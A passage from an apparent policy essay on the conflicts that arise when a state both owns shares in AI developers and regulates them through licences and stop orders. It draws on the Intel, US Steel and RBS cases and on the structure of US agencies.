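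In the two recent American cases, the government got faster compliance from the company in which it had no stake. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of the export-control letter of June 2026, while US Steel took days to give way over Granite City.

### Holding both

A state could both license AI developers and own shares in them. The shares would give the public some of the profits, and the licence would let the regulator inspect the developers and issue stop orders. A director appointed by the state might also warn the regulator early about plans it would want to examine, if the company agreed to let the director share them.

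If the state held shares in an AI company, it would lose money by enforcing its own rules. If a stop order cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion would lose about $4.3 billion. That is more than 400 times the roughly $10 million a year that the American AI testing body receives. Officials might never mention the loss when deciding on an order, but the Treasury would notice it, as would any household expecting a dividend. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also points to the regulatory conflicts such a stake could create.

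The state might also favour the companies it owned. If it held shares in OpenAI but none in Anthropic, Anthropic would have reason to suspect the motive behind any order against it. Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as Altman reportedly suggested, would reduce this problem. But the state would then profit from the group's success, and lose money when regulators slowed those developers down or a newcomer took their customers.

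Intel has warned investors in a filing that the government's shareholding, together with its "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company, could limit the deals Intel can make. Other shareholders cannot easily tell whether an official who calls the company is speaking as an investor or a regulator.

The usual remedy is to separate the state's roles as shareholder and regulator. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government held about 80% of the bank RBS and put its shares in a company that managed them at arm's length. In 2014 Britain's financial regulators still fined RBS £56 million over a computer failure that locked customers out of their accounts. A fund holding AI shares could work the same way, with no votes, no contact with the safety regulator and no say in its budget.

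In the United States, it would be hard to guarantee that the state's shareholdings and licensing power stay separate. The Commerce Department signed the Intel deal, its officials now exercise the US Steel vetoes, and it sent the letter that restricted Anthropic's models. Congress could put the two powers in different agencies, but after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a President could probably dismiss the heads of both.
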